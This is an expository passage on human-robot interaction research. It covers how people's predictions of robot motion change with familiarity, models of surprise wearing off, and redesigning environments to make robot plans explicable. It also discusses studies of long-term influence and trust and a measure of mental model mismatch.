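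The 25 online participants picked HERB's real movement from three videos 62% of the time before training and 77% afterwards. Guessing would have given 33%. They did best, at 84%, in situations they had seen during training, but didn't improve for two bottle positions not included in the training.

In a second experiment, HERB moved its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. A new group of 24 people improved from 34% to 48%. When HERB's usual movement was among the options, 48% chose it, and only 43% chose the movement they had just been trained on. Increasing the number of training videos to 21 or 29 didn't help. People who watched 29 did worse, although Dragan thinks this may have been chance. So training shifted people's expectations but didn't replace their idea of how an arm naturally moves. The first round of tests may also have shown people what to look for, so training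 might help less without it.

The first group rated the statement that HERB's motion made sense 6.56 out of 7 on average. Yet even in situations they had already watched, they failed to pick the right movement 16% of the time. Evidently, a movement can make sense to people who wouldn't have predicted it. Ratings of whether a movement was expected, predictable and unsurprising matched the predictions better, with a correlation of 0.73. If researchers can only collect ratings, asking whether a movement was surprising would probably work better than asking whether it made sense.

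Familiarity can also make people careless. In a third experiment, 16 people stood as close to HERB as they could while feeling sure that its arm wouldn't hit them. After training, they stood about 19 centimetres closer, and half were now within the arm's reach. The increase in the number of people standing too close was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but Dragan suggests that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer.

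### When surprise wears off

Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that explicable behaviour will matter less as people get used to robots' quirks. Legible and predictable behaviour would still be useful, because even someone who knows a robot perfectly can't tell which of two tables it is about to serve.

Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, turned this suspicion into a formula. Let $s$ be how inexplicable a plan is the first time a person sees it. Each time the robot repeats the plan, there is a probability $1-\gamma$ that the person stops minding. Over $T$ repetitions, the expected total is

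$$s+\gamma s+\gamma^2 s+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}s = s\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $s=1$, the total is 1.9 after two repetitions, 4.1 after five and 6.5 after ten. The total never exceeds 10, however often the robot repeats the plan. With $\gamma=0.5$, it never exceeds 2.

Kulkarni and colleagues assumed the discount and didn't test it on people. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that it always applies. In its experiment, 79 people supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. In one group, the robot always took its own best route, which looked wrong on the supervisor's map. These supervisors' trust averaged 0.39 out of 1 in the last round and had not changed significantly since the first (p = 0.85). In another group, the robot took the expected routes until a supervisor trusted it, then switched to its own. Trust in that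 group rose significantly and ended at 0.74.

The robot's task depended on the supervisor's level of trust, so people whose trust stayed the same saw the same odd route repeatedly. But trust differs from surprise, and supervisors could also stop the robot as soon as it did something odd. If they did, they never found out that its route worked. A customer who always gets their meal in the end may be more forgiving.

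### Changing the surroundings once

If surprise wears off, a designer can compare three ways of dealing with an odd plan. The robot can keep to it and let people get used to it. The robot can instead follow the plan people expect, which is less efficient every time. Or the designer can change the surroundings once, so that people expect what the robot was going to do anyway.

Suppose a robot's own route has a surprise score of 4 the first time, the expected route costs the robot 3 extra units, and barriers that make its own route look sensible cost 20. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and all these units count equally, the totals are:

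| Times the same person watches | Own route | Expected route | Own route with barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 26.1 | 30 | 20 |
| 50 | 39.8 | 150 | 20 |

Following the expected route has the lowest cost for up to six visits, and putting up barriers has the lowest cost from the seventh. If the designer can't put up barriers, the robot should start keeping to its own route at the same point, because the cost of following the expected route keeps growing while the person's surprise levels off. Reducing this one person's surprise would never justify barriers that cost more than 40.

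The robot waiter that doesn't fit between two restaurant tables can't take the expected route, so Kulkarni and colleagues had to weigh barriers only against surprise. Their program could block any of six passages, and they weighted barriers 30 times as heavily as surprise. The program put up no barriers for a customer who came once and two for a customer whom the robot would serve up to ten times.

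This result depends on how the program scores surprise. The score is the exponential of the number of extra steps, judged by the customer's mental model, so two extra steps score 7.4 and four score 54.6. A formula that grows more slowly could make the barriers a waste of money even for regulars.

The program also accounts for only one customer at a time. If a restaurant served a thousand people who each came once, every one of them would see the detour for the first time, so no discount would apply. The same two barriers would work for all of them. In the invented example, the barriers become as good an option as leaving people surprised with just five new visitors, while a single visitor would have to come back six times.

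Some changes also alter the robot's own plan. In a delivery problem, the observer thought a truck could be loaded wherever its driver was. The designer could add a rule that the driver must get out before anyone loads or unloads. Over ten repetitions, rules of this kind reduced the inexplicability score from 14.7 to 8.9 on average but raised the cost of each plan from 8.5 to 9.7. In one such problem, Kulkarni and colleagues found the rules were worthwhile for shorter periods but not for 50 repetitions, because by then the surprise would have worn off and the robot would still have to take the extra actions.

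Some of their changes amount to giving people information. In a grid problem, observers thought the robot could move diagonally. Removing that possibility from their expectations lowered the inexplicability score by 59% without making the robot's plans any longer. In practice, the researchers note, this might mean notifying people that the robot can't move diagonally in certain places. A sign on the wall could do this, so the robot wouldn't have to keep explaining it.

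### Meeting the same robot again

Few studies show how expectations change outside the laboratory. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that most research on robots in public places covers single encounters or pools different people's reactions, and that little of it follows the same people over time.

*Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) observed some returning customers at a coffee robot that made mistakes. On later visits, 71% stopped filming the robot, and 43% did something else while it worked, such as looking at their phones. Another finding fits the discount formula less well. The researchers saw 43% of the returning customers react when an earlier mistake did not happen again. One said, "oh it worked this time". All these percentages are rounded multiples of one seventh, so the group may have been as small as seven people.

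In the formula, repeating an oddity can only make it matter less. The formula doesn't account for people coming to expect the oddity and being surprised by normal behaviour. If the restaurant moved its tables apart and the waiter began to drive between them, customers might wonder what was wrong with the waiter, even though they had originally expected it to drive that way.

There is clearer evidence that people's responses to a robot change. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated self-driving car designed to slow other drivers down, for example by moving in front of them. Its programming relied on drivers always responding in the same way. Forty-five people chose their responses online, and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each met the car 36 times, on a motorway, at an intersection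 and at a roundabout.

At first the car often made people yield. By the end, the online participants passed it significantly more often, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded in the first place. The people at the wheel got significantly further along the road than in their first encounters. Participants had practised without the other car until they drove like experts, so better driving alone probably doesn't explain the change. Their behaviour suggests that they had learned to anticipate the car, though the experiment didn't measure what they believed about it.

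### When the robot's information is out of date

A robot that learns a mental model only once will keep acting on beliefs that people no longer hold. The warehouse robot might still explain the inspection rule to someone who has worked there for a year. Collecting new labels would help, but labels from experienced employees could be just as misleading about what a newcomer expects. The robot would need to track what each person has already seen.

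A robot's behavior also affects what people learn about it. If it always takes the route people expect, they never find out why it would choose another, so their expectation lasts. When that route is blocked, they may be as surprised as if they had never met the robot. A robot that follows its own plan gives people a chance to learn from it, but it confuses them first.

*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) treats this as a planning problem. The robot estimates how a person's mental model changes with each observation and uses the estimate to choose actions that will teach them something useful. The full problem is intractable, so the method can represent only fairly simple mental models. That may be enough to capture how heavy a robot arm feels to someone guiding it, but the preconditions and effects of a household robot's actions are much more complicated.

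*AToM* (2025) applies a similar idea to people and a robot who repeatedly meet at a doorway. The robot estimates where each person expects it to go and revises the estimate after each round. In one example, a person learned that the robot would avoid them and started moving more efficiently. The robot's first prediction was wrong, but its later predictions were more accurate because it accounted for the person's growing experience.

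Keeping a model of people up to date can also help a robot avoid erratic behaviour. According to *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), some earlier planners deliberately act unpredictably so that people don't settle into habits, which makes the robot harder to understand and reduces trust. The paper's method plans for how people's beliefs will change. In its user study, people trusted a robot using this method more than one that aimed only to influence them, and both robots did the task equally well.

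### Measuring the mismatch

To decide when to revise its model of a person, a robot needs some measure of how far the person's beliefs are from the truth. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) introduces one for people who teach a robot. Participants taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle with tokens of different shapes, colours and sizes. In each round, a participant showed the robot three tokens and wrote down what they meant to teach. The robot learned only from the tokens, so three blue ones taught it "blue", and three of different colours taught it that colours should differ.

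A language model compared the participant's intention with what the robot had learned, and the mismatch score for the round was

$$S = 1-\frac{\text{concepts learned that the person meant to teach}}{\text{all concepts learned}}.$$

If the robot learned nothing, the score was 1. The formula leaves out anything the person tried but failed to teach. In one of the paper's examples, someone wants to teach shapes and colours, but the robot learns only colours. The paper gives this a score of 0.5, but the formula gives 0 because the person meant to teach the only concept the robot learned.

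The 150 participants each had up to 25 rounds to teach the robot 13 concepts. Those who received feedback based on the mismatch score taught it an average of 10.52. Those who heard only whether the robot had learned something averaged 9.54, and those without such feedback averaged 8.88. The advantage over the simpler feedback was only just significant in a one-sided test.

Richter and colleagues conclude that the mismatch feedback gave people a better understanding of the robot, but the participants didn't report one. When asked whether they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned, the group that received this feedback averaged 2.06 out of 5, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 for the other groups. Since people may not be good judges of their own understanding, asking them to predict what the robot would learn from a new set of tokens would have tested that understanding more directly.

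The feedback used the average score over all rounds so far, which changes slowly when someone improves. After ten complete mismatches followed by ten perfect matches, the average is only 0.5, even though the person now knows how to teach the robot. Averaging only the last few rounds would track changes in the person's mental model more closely.
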